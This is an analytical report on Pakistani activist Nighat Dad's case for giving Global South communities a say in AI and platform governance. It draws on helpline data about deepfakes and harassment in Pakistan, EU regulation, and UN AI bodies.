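# Nighat Dad's argument for Global South inclusion in AI governance

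## Who Nighat Dad is and what the argument claims

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani lawyer and activist who works on the rights of internet users, especially on the online abuse of women. She founded and runs the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani non-profit. She also sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and she served on an expert body that advised the UN Secretary-General on artificial intelligence (AI). In op-eds, interviews and conference panels, Dad has argued that a few rich states and companies write the rules for AI and online platforms, while many of the people harmed live elsewhere and have little say. Her argument is about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that control how people build and use AI, but much of the material behind it is about social media, which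 Dad worked on before AI.

### Work and appointments

Dad studied law at the University of the Punjab and has practised criminal and family law. She set up the Digital Rights Foundation in 2012. Its press release *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General's High-level Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists its fields as free speech online, privacy, data protection and online violence against women. Under Dad, the Foundation launched Pakistan's first Cyber Harassment Helpline, which offers victims support and legal advice, according to her World Economic Forum biography, *Nighat Dad*.

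In *How activists want to bring Global Majority perspectives into EU tech policy* (2025), Dad told the German journalist Dachwitz that governments in the region had introduced rules against disinformation, terrorism and cybercrime, and had often used them to suppress dissent. The Foundation therefore began to watch governments as well as platforms, along with dealings between the two that the public rarely hears about. Dad's arguments since then have reflected a distrust of both companies and states.

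In May 2020, Facebook, now Meta, announced Dad as one of the first members of its Oversight Board. According to Dawn's *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content*, she wrote on Twitter that she joined because she believed in the Board's independence and in its influence over decisions that matter for human rights, women's rights and freedom of expression. The Board deals with content moderation, the rules and systems a platform uses to remove, limit or keep what its users post. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can take a case to the Board, and Meta can refer cases too. Oversight Board (2024) describes its case decisions as binding on Meta, unless carrying them out could violate the law.

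The Board's advice on wider policy has less force. Meta must respond to a recommendation within 60 days but generally need not follow it, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. MediaPost counts over 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, of which Meta implemented about 75%. The Board's own website lists more than 250, with 60% in place or in progress. By either count Meta has acted on most of them, but neither count measures how much the changes did for users outside the United States and Europe. Meta funds the Board through a trust. The Board deals with AI mainly through what people post and how Meta moderates it. In 2024, for example, Meta agreed to change how it labels AI-made or altered content, in line with the Board's opinion.

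The UN advisory body, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, could make recommendations but had no power to bind a state or a company. Secretary-General António Guterres announced it on 26 October 2023, with 39 members from government, business, the technology community, universities and civil society (organisations independent of government and business, such as rights groups, and the academics and activists who work with them). Dawn (2023) listed its immediate tasks as building a scientific consensus on AI's risks, helping to use AI for the UN's development goals, and strengthening international cooperation on governance. According to the Foundation's press release, the body was expected to help governments set up and run governance mechanisms "over the course of years". By February 2026, the listing for a recorded conversation, Tahaffuz's *Digital Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), described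 Dad as a former member.

When she joined the UN advisory board, Dad said in a statement through the Foundation that she would bring "a global majority world perspective" to the discussions and stress the human rights problems that new technologies may cause for marginalised communities. She wanted to address "real-time threats and vulnerabilities", emphasising harm that is already happening. She planned to do this "through an intersectional lens", meaning with attention to how disadvantages such as gender, religion and poverty combine. In an interview for The News' *Nighat Dad joins UN chief's AI advisory board* (2023), she described her role as that of a global expert on human rights, which is different from representing Pakistan. She still thought it good that people from countries like Pakistan would take part, so that the Global North would not dominate the conversation alone.

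### Global South and Global Majority

"Global South", the older and more familiar of the two terms in this debate, covers the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, as opposed to the richer Global North. Some scholars want it to mean more than a region. Png (2022) connects it with colonial legacies and with the people harmed by an economy run from elsewhere. Png also quotes other researchers who use the term as a call to study how excluded and silenced populations live with data and AI.

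Dad usually prefers the term "Global Majority", which shifts attention from countries to people. Dachwitz defines it as a collective name for people of African, Asian, Indigenous, Latin American or mixed backgrounds, about 85 percent of the world's population. It can appear alongside "Global South", as in Carnegie Endowment (2024), which refers to experts whose work concerns the Global Majority and to governments and individuals in the Global South.

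Dad uses "global majority" more loosely than Dachwitz defines it. In a December 2022 op-ed, part of Context's *Nighat Dad* collection, she used it geographically, writing of "the global majority beyond the United States and Europe". A year later, speaking to The News, she contrasted it with "the Global North or white people", which is closer to Dachwitz's definition. The partners in the Global Majority House, a Brussels initiative that Dad helped to start, include a citizens' association from Bosnia and Herzegovina, a European country. All three uses cover people with little say in how the rules are written. That makes the term somewhat vague for counting people, but it fits the argument well enough, because a woman in Lahore may have as little say in her own government's decisions as in those of a company in California.

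### The argument in five steps

No known essay by Dad sets out the whole argument. The closest source is an answer of a few minutes that she gave on 15 December 2024, on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #174 Human Rights Impacts of AI on Marginalized Populations* (2024) includes the machine-generated transcript. This report reconstructs the steps below from that answer and other texts, and the numbering is not Dad's.

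1. A few countries make AI systems and platforms, and people everywhere use them.
2. The failures of these products fall hardest on the people their makers know least.
3. Those people have little part in writing the rules.
4. Rules written without them will miss the harm or make it worse.
5. Affected communities and civil society, and not only governments, must therefore share in the decisions.

Dad said on a panel in 2024 that in the past others designed and built technology that was then "dumped in our regions", where people had no say in the design, and that the same is now true of AI tools. The Carnegie Endowment likewise describes the production of AI as centralised in the Global North. But another panellist, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, spoke of the United States and other countries as being in an AI race with China, which many lists count as part of the Global South.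 It is therefore safer to say that production is centralised in a few countries. Dad's argument depends only on that claim, because a Pakistani user has no more say over a model from Beijing than over one from San Francisco.

Dad's main example of unequal harm is the deepfake, an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. A fake sexual image can hurt a woman anywhere, but Dad argued that the risk is greater in conservative societies that tie a family's honour to women's bodies. A developer who has never lived in such a society may rate the image as embarrassing when it is dangerous. Rasha Younes of Human Rights Watch described a similar problem to the same panel. She said automated moderation on platforms often mistakes posts about LGBTQ life for harmful content, especially in languages other than English, including the many dialects of Arabic.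 Dad also named health care, climate monitoring and translation among AI's benefits, but added that these too depend on how people develop and deploy the technology.

Dad told the panel, while sitting on the UN body, that conversations about governing AI were "very much concentrated in some global North countries". Her own seats on two prominent international bodies look like evidence against this, and companies can point to their own efforts. Amy Colando of Microsoft told the same panel about a fellowship that brings in people from Africa, Latin America, Asia and Eastern Europe to inform the company's approach to responsible AI. Dad's answer is about influence, which a count of seats can neither prove nor disprove. Speaking to Dachwitz about policy debates in general, she said that people from the Global Majority often feel like guests, "heard, but not truly included": they give their input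 and then step aside, unsure what anyone will do with it.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, for which Dad offers two mechanisms. The first is poor fit. Platforms based in the United States have followed policies rooted in the First Amendment, the American constitution's guarantee of free speech, and she told Dachwitz that a single approach to speech and harm cannot serve every country. The second is misuse. A regulation may work where courts and voters can hold a government to account, but a government elsewhere may borrow the same language to silence its critics. Adnan (2025), in *Inclusive AI policies urged*, reports that Dad applied the point to AI at a Lahore festival in January 2025 and warned against adopting Global North frameworks wholesale.

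The step as worded is probably too strong, though, given Dad's own remarks. She called the EU's data protection law a "global gold standard" that has influenced laws in her region, and said she would welcome it if platforms applied the transparency duties in the EU's Digital Services Act worldwide. Europeans wrote both laws for Europe, so rules made without the Global Majority can still help it. The defensible version of the step is that such rules are more likely to miss local harm and easier to abuse. This weaker claim still supports the conclusion, but with less urgency, and it has to be judged on evidence about particular laws.

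Dad's argument still gives governments a role. She told Dachwitz that states should hold companies accountable, because only they have the power to, and then asked who watches the states. Her answer was civil society, academics and activists, acting as a "balancing force". An episode from 2023 shows why she separates a country's government from its people. Dawn's *Digital rights activist makes Pakistan's presence felt at democracy summit* reported that Pakistan did not officially attend a democracy summit held by the United States, but that Dad spoke there about women journalists, human rights defenders and other marginalised groups. No Pakistani would have spoken for these groups if only the state had been invited.

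These texts give two reasons for sharing decisions without clearly separating them. The practical reason is that people close to the harm know things that rule-makers do not, and Dad points to her partners' experience with risk assessments and crisis protocols. The fairness reason is that people who live under a rule should have a part in making it. The practical reason depends on the fourth step, so evidence that outsiders often write good rules would weaken it, but not the fairness reason. Dad rarely says which reason she is relying on. This affects how to judge success, which would mean better rules under the practical reason and a real share in the decision under the fairness reason.

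Dad sees AI harms as a more sophisticated extension of the digital harms her organisation has handled for years. This is convincing for deepfakes, because an AI tool makes the image, a platform spreads it, and the victim is often the same kind of person who called the helpline before. It is less obvious for AI systems that screen job applicants or read medical scans, where there may be no post to take down and no platform to complain to. Applying lessons from content moderation to these systems needs a separate argument.

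### Main texts and talks

- 16 December 2022, platforms: op-ed for Context on the decline of Twitter.
- 2023, platforms: remarks at the US democracy summit, reported by Dawn.
- 8 October 2023, AI: Internet Governance Forum's *Lightning Talk #132 Global South perspectives on governing AI* (2023), a session that Dad moderated. The Foundation wrote the description.
- 26 and 27 October 2023, AI: the statement on joining the UN advisory body, and the interview with The News.
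- 12 January 2024, AI: op-ed for Context on elections.
- 15 December 2024, AI: the Internet Governance Forum panel, with the transcript at Digital Watch.
- January 2025, AI: the panel in Lahore, which Adnan paraphrased.
- 2025, platforms: the interview with Dachwitz on EU regulation.
- 18 February 2026, AI: publication date of the conversation on privacy and deepfakes that Tahaffuz lists.
- 7 April 2026, AI: HumanX's *Whose Safety?* (2026), a roundtable in San Francisco that drew on Dad's work. The published summary comes close to the first three steps, but the wording is the organisers'.

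## Who bears the harm when AI and platforms are designed elsewhere

In December 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) and cut its safety teams, Dad wrote in her op-ed for Context that the cuts had put Americans and Europeans in the same position as everyone else. She argued that technology companies had always marketed their products to the Global Majority "as an afterthought" and given it a small fraction of the safety resources they gave the Global North. The Foundation had seen the results through its helpline. Fake hashtags trended for hours, posts inciting violence against activists and journalists spread, and clumsy automated systems censored too broadly.

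The op-ed and Dad's later remarks on AI together imply that companies design for rich markets and employ few safety staff for other markets. As a result, their moderators and software misjudge local speech, so abuse stays up or lawful posts come down, and the victims have few remedies. The evidence for these harms is stronger than the evidence that companies neglect these markets.

### Design and safety staff

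Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit (2026) give two examples of design that fits Pakistani users badly in *2025 Helpline Annual Report*. WhatsApp's "View Once" photos disappear after the recipient opens them, so a woman who receives a threat or an explicit image may have no evidence to show anyone. Phone sharing and surveillance within households are also common in Pakistan, where 58% of women own a mobile phone, against 93% of men. The first problem would also affect a victim in Berlin, but the second is closer to Dad's point, because a designer who assumes one phone per adult may not consider that a woman's husband or brother might use hers.

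Dad gave no figures for safety spending. For Twitter, the nearest public figures are staff counts the company gave to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The Independent reported that safety employees and contractors fell by 30% worldwide between October 2022 and May 2023, from 4,062 to 2,849, and by 45% in Asia-Pacific. Public policy staff fell by slightly less in the region than worldwide. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) records a fall from 15 to 4 in Asia-Pacific, or 73%, and eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives a global cut of 78%.

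So Asia-Pacific lost more than its share of safety staff, and four policy employees are few for a region with more than half of the world's people. But these figures don't confirm Dad's comparison, because she was describing resources before Musk arrived and because the region includes rich countries such as Australia and Japan.

### Moderation in Urdu and other languages

Harassment in Pakistan often relies on coded language, local slang, and religious or political insinuation, according to a Foundation report that Dawn covered in May 2026. Human moderators and automated systems both misread it and leave threatening posts up. The report calls this more a problem of context than of language, which makes it harder to fix. A moderator can translate an insinuation of blasphemy correctly and not know that it may expose someone to mob violence.

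Other complaints also concern moderation in languages other than English. After the rape and murder of a seven-year-old girl in Sargodha in June 2026, AI-generated videos on TikTok dramatised the crime and spread misogynistic falsehoods about it. In *Violation Even After Death* (2026), Digital Rights Foundation responded by calling for stronger moderation in regional languages. Yasal Munim of Media Matters for Democracy, a Pakistani media group, said in Chaudhary's *From manipulation to the ballot box* (2024) that Meta and Twitter add context to misleading posts in English but do not do the same for Urdu content.

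None of these sources gives the number of moderators who read Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto or Sindhi, or an error rate to compare with the one for English. The claim therefore depends on testimony from people who handle complaints, who see the failures but not the posts that moderators judged correctly. Their testimony is good evidence that the failures happen, but not of how much more often they happen in Urdu than in English. Sarwar and colleagues ask platforms for country-level reports on harms, enforcement and response times, which would help settle this.

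There is less evidence about platforms removing lawful speech. Freelance journalists in Balochistan and Sindh, many of whom live on income from their social media pages, told the helpline about unexplained account restrictions and shrinking audiences. In 2025 the helpline logged 63 complaints about disabled accounts and 17 about censorship. Some of these restrictions may be software mistakes, but others could be correct decisions or responses to government requests, and users often can't tell which.

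### What the helpline figures show

The helpline received 3,012 new cases in 2025, and 2,586 of them concerned online harassment. Only 32 cases, about 1%, explicitly involved generative AI or deepfakes. The table shows Sarwar and colleagues' counts by gender for some of the main complaints.

| Complaint, 2025 | Women and trans women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | 203 | 469 |
| Hacking | 317 | 281 |
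| Image-based abuse | 295 | 60 |
| Sextortion | 260 | 33 |
| Intimate images shared without consent | 129 | 20 |
| Generative AI or deepfakes | 30 | 2 |

Women are the main victims in every category of sexual or image-based abuse, which supports Dad's claim about who bears the harm. The figures give less support to her emphasis on AI. There were fewer AI cases than in 2024, although Sarwar and colleagues warn that this may not mean less abuse. They believe AI content has shifted from private individuals towards public events, such as the sexualised images of women as flood victims that circulated in September 2025. Some AI cases may also be counted under "image-based abuse", which includes edited pictures.

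Press coverage has made the overall trend look worse than it is. ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s Online Harassment Problem Is Getting Worse* (2026) reported a rise from 2,029 cases in 2024 to 3,012 in 2025, but the first figure covers only May to December. Both figures average roughly 250 cases a month. For all of 2024, Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline 2024* counted 3,171 requests, slightly more than in 2025.

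Helpline calls can't measure how common abuse is, because the people with the least access to help may never call. Only 3% of the helpline's 2025 cases came from Balochistan and 0.26% from Gilgit-Baltistan, and fewer than half of Pakistani women used mobile internet in 2024.

Dad claimed more in public than these data support. In the Digital Rights Foundation's *Rise in Cases Involving Minors Flags Urgent Child Online Safety Crisis* (2026), she said that "AI is scaling harm at speed" and that nearly one in four women globally already experience AI-enabled abuse. The figure in the helpline report comes from a UN Women study of women in public life, who are more exposed to abuse than most women. Dad also cited a 28% rise in cases involving minors, from 124 to 159, but that count covers all kinds of complaints, whether or not they involved AI.

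In *Undress, Redress, Oppress*, an article in the Foundation's magazine, Sajjad (2025) writes that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic, but attributes this only to "global research" and gives no date, sample or method. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not measure how many women in Pakistan face such videos.

WhatsApp alone accounted for 34% of the helpline's cases, and its encryption prevents the company from reading messages, so better Urdu-language moderators would do little for a woman whose blackmailer writes to her privately.

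### A deepfake and its consequences

On 16 November 2025, Benazir Shah, editor of the Pakistani fact-checking service Geo Fact Check, posted on X about an AI-generated video that showed her dancing in a London bar. Sajjad does not identify the tool used to make it, but explains that such videos now take little skill. Forgers used to need practice with editing software and often produced sloppy work, but now a smartphone user can give a free app a woman's photograph and a short instruction.

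Shah named the account that had shared the video and appealed to the information minister, who responded positively. The press covered the story, and users reported the video to X for targeted harassment, but it was still online when Sajjad's article appeared on 1 December. X allows AI-generated content and has rules against impersonation, but Sajjad says it enforces those rules inconsistently.

A rule about explicit images would not cover a video of a woman dancing, because it contains no nudity. Sarwar and colleagues describe such cases as typical of South Asia, where an abuser can damage a woman's reputation with an ordinary photograph and a suggestive caption, emoji or song. The example shows how a definition written elsewhere can fail, and it fits Dad's argument about honour in conservative societies.

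Shah could answer from a public platform, which other women don't have. A student from Swat quoted in Khan's *Emerging Technologies in Pakistan* (2025) said that fake images there target women who are not even online. A journalist from Gilgit-Baltistan described an AI-made image that political opponents used to defame a female politician. The police arrested its maker, but many people who saw the image never learned that it was fake.

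The most detailed account of how a family responds involves real photographs. A woman told the helpline that a man she had met on Facebook used her pictures to extort money, then posted them under her name. Relatives and neighbours accused her of uploading them herself, her sisters-in-law suggested that her husband divorce her, and she became afraid to leave the house. A fake could bring the same punishment if relatives and neighbours believed it was real.

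### Where victims can turn

The Foundation used special reporting channels to send urgent cases directly to platforms 221 times in 2025. TikTok took 1.6 days to respond on average, Facebook 5.4 and Instagram 6.1, though some cases took 28 to 90 days or longer. YouTube replied in 2.4 days on average but rejected a high proportion of requests, usually with a standard message that the content broke no rules. The platforms responded faster than the word "abandoned", which Dad used in 2022, would suggest, but these are responses to an experienced organisation, and most victims have only the ordinary report button. There are also no matching figures for a helpline in Europe or the United States, so these response times don't establish that Pakistani victims wait longer.

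Women in rich countries face the same abuse. *The horrors of AI* (The News, January 2026) noted that Britain's media regulator was investigating X over sexual deepfakes made with its chatbot, Grok. The British case suggests that the inequality lies partly in how much a victim's own state can do about a foreign company.

In Pakistan, much of the difficulty comes from the country's own law enforcement. The National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency has offices in 15 cities, and only 51% of the helpline's harassment cases came from those cities. The agency's online portal often fails to respond, or requires the complainant to appear in person. One woman journalist said that the agency closed her case after nearly a year because it could not trace the internet addresses behind fake accounts. A woman in one of Khan's focus groups said that police are reluctant to act on AI-generated images unless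 the victim is important.

The authorities do sometimes act, as shown by Pakistan Press Foundation's *NCCIA arrests 39 in Lahore over alleged AI-generated blackmail*. But official advice can still put the burden on women, as in Pakistan Press Foundation's *Interior Minister urges women to avoid sharing personal photos amid rising cybercrime*. That advice is little use to the women in Swat who share nothing online. Better platform design would reduce the number of victims who need the police, but it wouldn't provide an office in cities that lack one.

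### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Dad wrote in *The deepfake elections are here* that deepfakes can influence voters and eventually affect election results. The article appeared on 12 January 2024, days after Bangladesh voted and four weeks before Pakistan did. She pointed to articles praising Bangladesh's government that were attributed to experts who may not have existed, and to a virtual rally that used a cloned voice of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister. She thought the danger was greater where many voters lack digital skills and get their news mainly from TikTok, Facebook and YouTube.

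Dad was right that campaigns would use the technology. A misleading clip of Khan at a rally drew more than two million views on TikTok, and his party shared an AI-generated victory speech before officials announced the results, as Chaudhary reported. The clip's views don't show that it changed any votes, and the speech couldn't have changed any because it was released after the polls closed. The speech could still damage trust in the vote count, which was Dad's other worry.

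Deepfakes made up less than 2% of the false and misleading content in Bangladesh's election, according to Diya (2024) in *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms*. Nearly half of that content involved "cheapfakes", meaning photos, audio or video altered with basic tools. These figures don't measure influence, and one widely believed deepfake could matter more than a hundred crude edits. Dad's claim that deepfakes *can* affect a result is hard to refute, but neither country's election provides evidence that they did. The 2% figure is also not a safe guide to later elections, because AI tools have improved greatly since early 2024.

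Diya's argument weakens Dad's forecast but strengthens her wider case. At the time, Meta's policy on manipulated media applied only to deepfakes, so it missed the cruder edits that voters in the Global Majority mostly saw. Warning labels were mostly in English. Dad concentrated on deepfakes in her op-ed, and so shared the priorities that Diya blamed for this gap.

A fake image can harm women in politics even if it doesn't change any votes, because it can drive a candidate out of public life. According to Dawn's *Report notes use of AI for violence against women*, the Foundation's helpline report for 2023 found that people were using generative AI against women in public life around the time of Pakistan's general election.

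### Hope and fear about AI

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, objects to accounts of technology in the Global South that dwell on danger. In an interview, Abdelsattar's *'Fear is a privilege'* (2025), she argues that Westerners worry about what they may lose, while people in countries such as India, Kenya and Brazil see what they may gain. She describes Venezuelan refugees who run small online businesses and single mothers in the Philippines who make AI films while their children sleep. She argues that policy built on fear stops people from experimenting.

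The Foundation's research supports part of this. Khan's paper, dated December 2025 and released in January 2026, drew on 11 focus groups with 79 journalists and students, a survey that 60 of them answered, and 4 expert interviews. Asked what worried them, 65% of survey respondents chose loss of privacy, 63% disinformation and 50% censorship using AI. Yet 85% agreed that AI is a great tool for journalists. Most (72%) expected AI to have a mixture of good and bad effects on media and free expression, while 25% expected a positive effect and 3%, or two people, a negative one.

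Sixty volunteers can't represent Pakistan. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this one included only journalists, students and others in the media. About three in five focus group participants were men, which is awkward for a paper with a feminist approach. The discussions are more useful for showing how people experience a problem or benefit. A woman journalist in Balochistan runs a channel alone because AI tools do the voice-overs and editing she can't afford to pay for. A journalist in Gilgit-Baltistan finds AI of little use for research because data on local issues are missing, a practical example of Dad's complaint about products made elsewhere.

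One student in Islamabad used a phrase close to Arora's but meant something gloomier. He said people from a developing country lack the luxury of deciding whether AI is good or bad, and must use it or fall behind. High use of AI may therefore reflect a lack of choice as well as hope, and Arora's examples don't distinguish between the two.

Arora and Dad largely agree on women's safety. Arora calls it rational for women to stay offline because of deepfake pornography, and says that designers should build for the most vulnerable. *Geographies of Hope*, by Huang, Arora and Zarzycka, criticises top-down regulation of AI risks and calls for community-led responses to deepfakes. Dad sees benefits in AI as well as risks, and her foreword to the 2025 helpline report proposes using it to detect threats earlier and help survivors.

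Arora and Dad differ more over the companies. Arora says that many people see their own governments as a bigger obstacle than Big Tech, and that rich companies can refuse a state's demand to remove content. Dad partly agrees in her 2022 op-ed, where she credits platforms with giving space to views that the state had suppressed. But she also argues that Twitter had never built accountable systems to protect its users, which left them exposed when the company changed hands.

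## Who writes the rules and what inclusion would mean

A company that won't protect its users by choice may do so if a regulator forces it, but few regulators control a market too important for a large platform to lose. The European Union (EU) does, which is why Dad has taken her case to Brussels. In the 2025 interview with Dachwitz, she said the EU needs to recognise that its regulations have "global ripple effects".

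### How European rules travel

This is usually called the Brussels effect. EU rules spread because governments elsewhere copy them, or because companies find it easier to run one system worldwide than a separate one for Europe. Dad's example of copying is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. She hopes companies will extend the transparency duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) worldwide. The DSA covers how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. In the interview, Dad discusses platform rules but not AI laws.

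A foreign law can influence a country's legislation without protecting anyone there. According to *DRF Annual Report 2025* (Jawad, 2026), the Foundation found in a study of voters' data launched in January 2025 that Pakistan still had no comprehensive data protection law and that a 2023 bill contained loopholes. Pakistanis could not yet rely on that bill for protection, however much the GDPR had influenced it.

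The evidence that companies export the DSA is weaker still. Many people expected the law to shape global standards on hate speech and disinformation, but by June 2025 this had "yet to materialize", according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How South Asians in the EU Can Use Digital Services Act* (2025). Five months earlier, the Center's *Global South Can Leverage EU Digital Services Act Principles* (2025) had described the opposite fear, a "dark Brussels effect" in which companies tackle hate and disinformation in Europe at the expense of smaller markets. The Center works with Dad's Foundation in a South Asian coalition, so it is not neutral. It also gives no figures for any staff or money that companies have moved to Europe.

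Transparency is probably easier to extend beyond the EU than moderation. The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish assessments of the risks they create, and anyone in Lahore can read them at no extra cost to the company. Moderating Urdu posts to EU standards would require hiring people. The assessments cover risks within the EU, though, so a Pakistani reader learns how a company thinks about harm but perhaps little about harm in Pakistan.

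When Dachwitz asked whether EU policymakers were aware of the responsibility that comes with setting global standards, Dad replied, "I don't think that they are." She said she deeply respects the EU's work but sometimes sees an assumption that the rest of the world should simply adopt it. Agustina Del Campo of CELE, an Argentine research centre on free expression, focused more on Europe's "first-mover advantage" than on whether other countries adopt its model. She told Jahangir (2024), in *Advocates and Researchers Set Up “Global Majority House” in Brussels*, that this advantage lets Europe define the concepts for a whole generation of platform laws. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, similarly argues that digital standards in general contain the assumptions of the people who write them and leave everyone else to bear the burden of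 adapting.

Some Americans also object to EU rules. *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, argued that the DSA compels censorship worldwide and infringes on Americans' free speech. House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* replied that the law makes companies remove illegal content, much as American laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright do. The Americans who object have a legislature that can demand documents from technology companies, as this committee did from nine of them, while Dad's partners have no comparable power.

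### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI and covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Other governments can copy it as they copied the GDPR, so this part of Dad's reasoning applies directly to the AI Act.

The Act's effect on companies depends on which duty applies. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and to test the models that pose the most serious risks. A developer that offers one model everywhere does this work once, and users in Pakistan may benefit. But the Act also regulates software that screens job applicants, and a vendor could check it for bias against Europeans and sell an unchecked version in Karachi. Even a shared model may be safer only in the languages and situations that its developer tested.

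There is little direct evidence so far. The European Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Rights in the MENA Region* (2025), a summary of a meeting between Middle Eastern rights groups and EU policymakers, says that protections in the DSA and the AI Act rarely extend to users in the Global South. This is the campaigners' judgement, made before many of the AI Act's duties applied, but it suggests that people outside Europe should not count on the Act to protect them.

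### Guests and participants

Dad says people from the Global Majority feel like guests in policy debates, a complaint about what happens after they have spoken. She wants policymakers to hear from Global Majority groups directly "rather than through third parties who speak on our behalf". She also asks European institutions to create spaces for "co-creation", but does not ask for a vote or a veto.

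That leaves the standard for inclusion rather open. One reasonable reading is that included groups help choose the questions and find out what happened to their answers, whereas consulted groups answer questions that officials have chosen. The European Commission's meetings on the DSA look closer to consultation. CADE's *EU Commission holds fourth civil society roundtable on Digital Services Act implementation* (2026) describes an online session that the Commission hosted in February 2026 as part of a structured dialogue. Regular meetings are better than a single invitation, but they don't show that anyone's advice changed how the Commission enforces the law.

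A July 2025 workshop in Brussels on AI governance came closer to what Dad wants. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Learning from the Global Majority* (2026) lists Stellenbosch University in South Africa and the Latin American groups Colnodo and LAPIN among the workshop's co-organisers, so people from the Global Majority could influence the programme as well as speak. But sharing control of an event is easier than sharing control of a law, and a workshop makes no rules.

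Dad makes the same complaint about AI. In her foreword to Jawad's report, she recalls telling a roundtable at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 that AI governance without diverse voices is "a blueprint written by the few, for the few".

The organisers of the April 2026 roundtable at HumanX, an AI industry conference, said it would cover responsibility "beyond Western compliance". Their description does not include what Dad said or whether any company changed a product or policy afterwards.

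### The Global Majority House

Dad's proposed remedy in Europe was a permanent base in Brussels, the Global Majority House. Seven organisations were leading the plan when Jahangir reported it in November 2024: the Digital Rights Foundation; CELE; 7amleh, which defends Palestinian and Arab digital rights; the Myanmar Internet Project; Zašto ne, from Bosnia and Herzegovina; The London Story, a group from the Indian diaspora; and What to Fix, a non-profit that works on platform accountability. Dad did not name CELE when she listed the partners for Dachwitz in 2025, but neither Jahangir nor Dachwitz reports that it had left.

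The partners planned to share an office, host events and perhaps lodge visiting activists, so that groups without staff in Brussels could meet officials more often. They especially hoped to use the DSA's provisions on data access and complaints to address problems such as the moderation of content in minority languages. Dad told Dachwitz that they did not want to duplicate the work of European groups, many of which they had invited to a roundtable in December.

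The partners also argued that Europe had something to learn. Victoire Rio of What to Fix told Jahangir that her side began warning six years earlier about platforms sharing advertising revenue in Myanmar without regulation, which gave people a financial reason to post harmful material. She said Europe was only starting to acknowledge the problem and had missed chances to address it in the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. Her example supports Dad's practical case for inclusion, because people outside Europe saw the risk before European lawmakers did.

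It is unclear whether the House ever opened. Asked in 2025 whether it would be a physical space, Dad answered, "That's the idea." Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Majority House* (2025) lists the project as active, but the directory last updated the entry in January 2025. Jawad describes the Foundation's international work in 2025 in detail without mentioning the House. Dad had said that the partners would explore funding from the Commission and other European bodies, and she later spoke of growing aid cuts. Money may therefore have been a problem, though no source confirms this. Commission funding would have made the House partly dependent on an institution it was meant to influence.

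Principles published by EFF (2026), an American digital rights group, call for DSA enforcement that draws on experience outside the EU, including that of Global Majority scholars and grassroots movements. In South Asia, the Foundation launched the Digital Accountability Collective South Asia in January 2025 with partners from Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. By the end of the year it had five members, including a Nepali group and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. The collective presses platforms from within the region, so it doesn't have to pay for an office in Brussels, but it has no regulator there to work with.

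### Counting who takes part in AI governance

The best-known figures on exclusion come from the UN advisory body on which Dad served. For its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body checked which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. A press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* compares the 118 with the UN's 193 member states, which makes the excluded share 61%.

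The contrast is sharper because of which initiatives the body counted. One of the seven was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, so no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. The body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, as it acknowledged in a footnote. If it had counted these, almost every country would have been party to at least one initiative. The figure of 118 therefore shows that Global South governments are missing from the groups that rich states form among themselves, not that they are excluded from every discussion of AI. It also covers only governments, while Dad is mainly concerned with communities and civil society.

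Evidence beyond that one count supports the wider diagnosis. *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, also found that developed countries dominate AI governance initiatives and that most developing countries have little influence over AI's direction.

### What changed by late 2026

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first main summit in its series to be held in the Global South. Britain, South Korea and France hosted the earlier ones. A host can shape the agenda and the guest list, which matters if inclusion means helping to choose which questions are discussed. But these summits end in non-binding declarations.

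The UN also acted on two of the advisory body's seven recommendations, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Guterres calls the panel's science "drawn from every region, and available to every government". The panel warned that governments were basing decisions about AI on evidence and perspectives that often conflict and may not reflect local realities. This warning is close to Dad's argument about poor fit, though the panel can only assess evidence and cannot make rules.

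The General Assembly set up the other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) listed governments, technology companies, academics and civil society as participants. APC (2026), an international network of civil society groups, reported that its programme director, Raman Jit Singh Chima, gave a keynote during the high-level governmental segment. Other groups sent demands in advance, and APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called for a "Global South-led AI paradigm".

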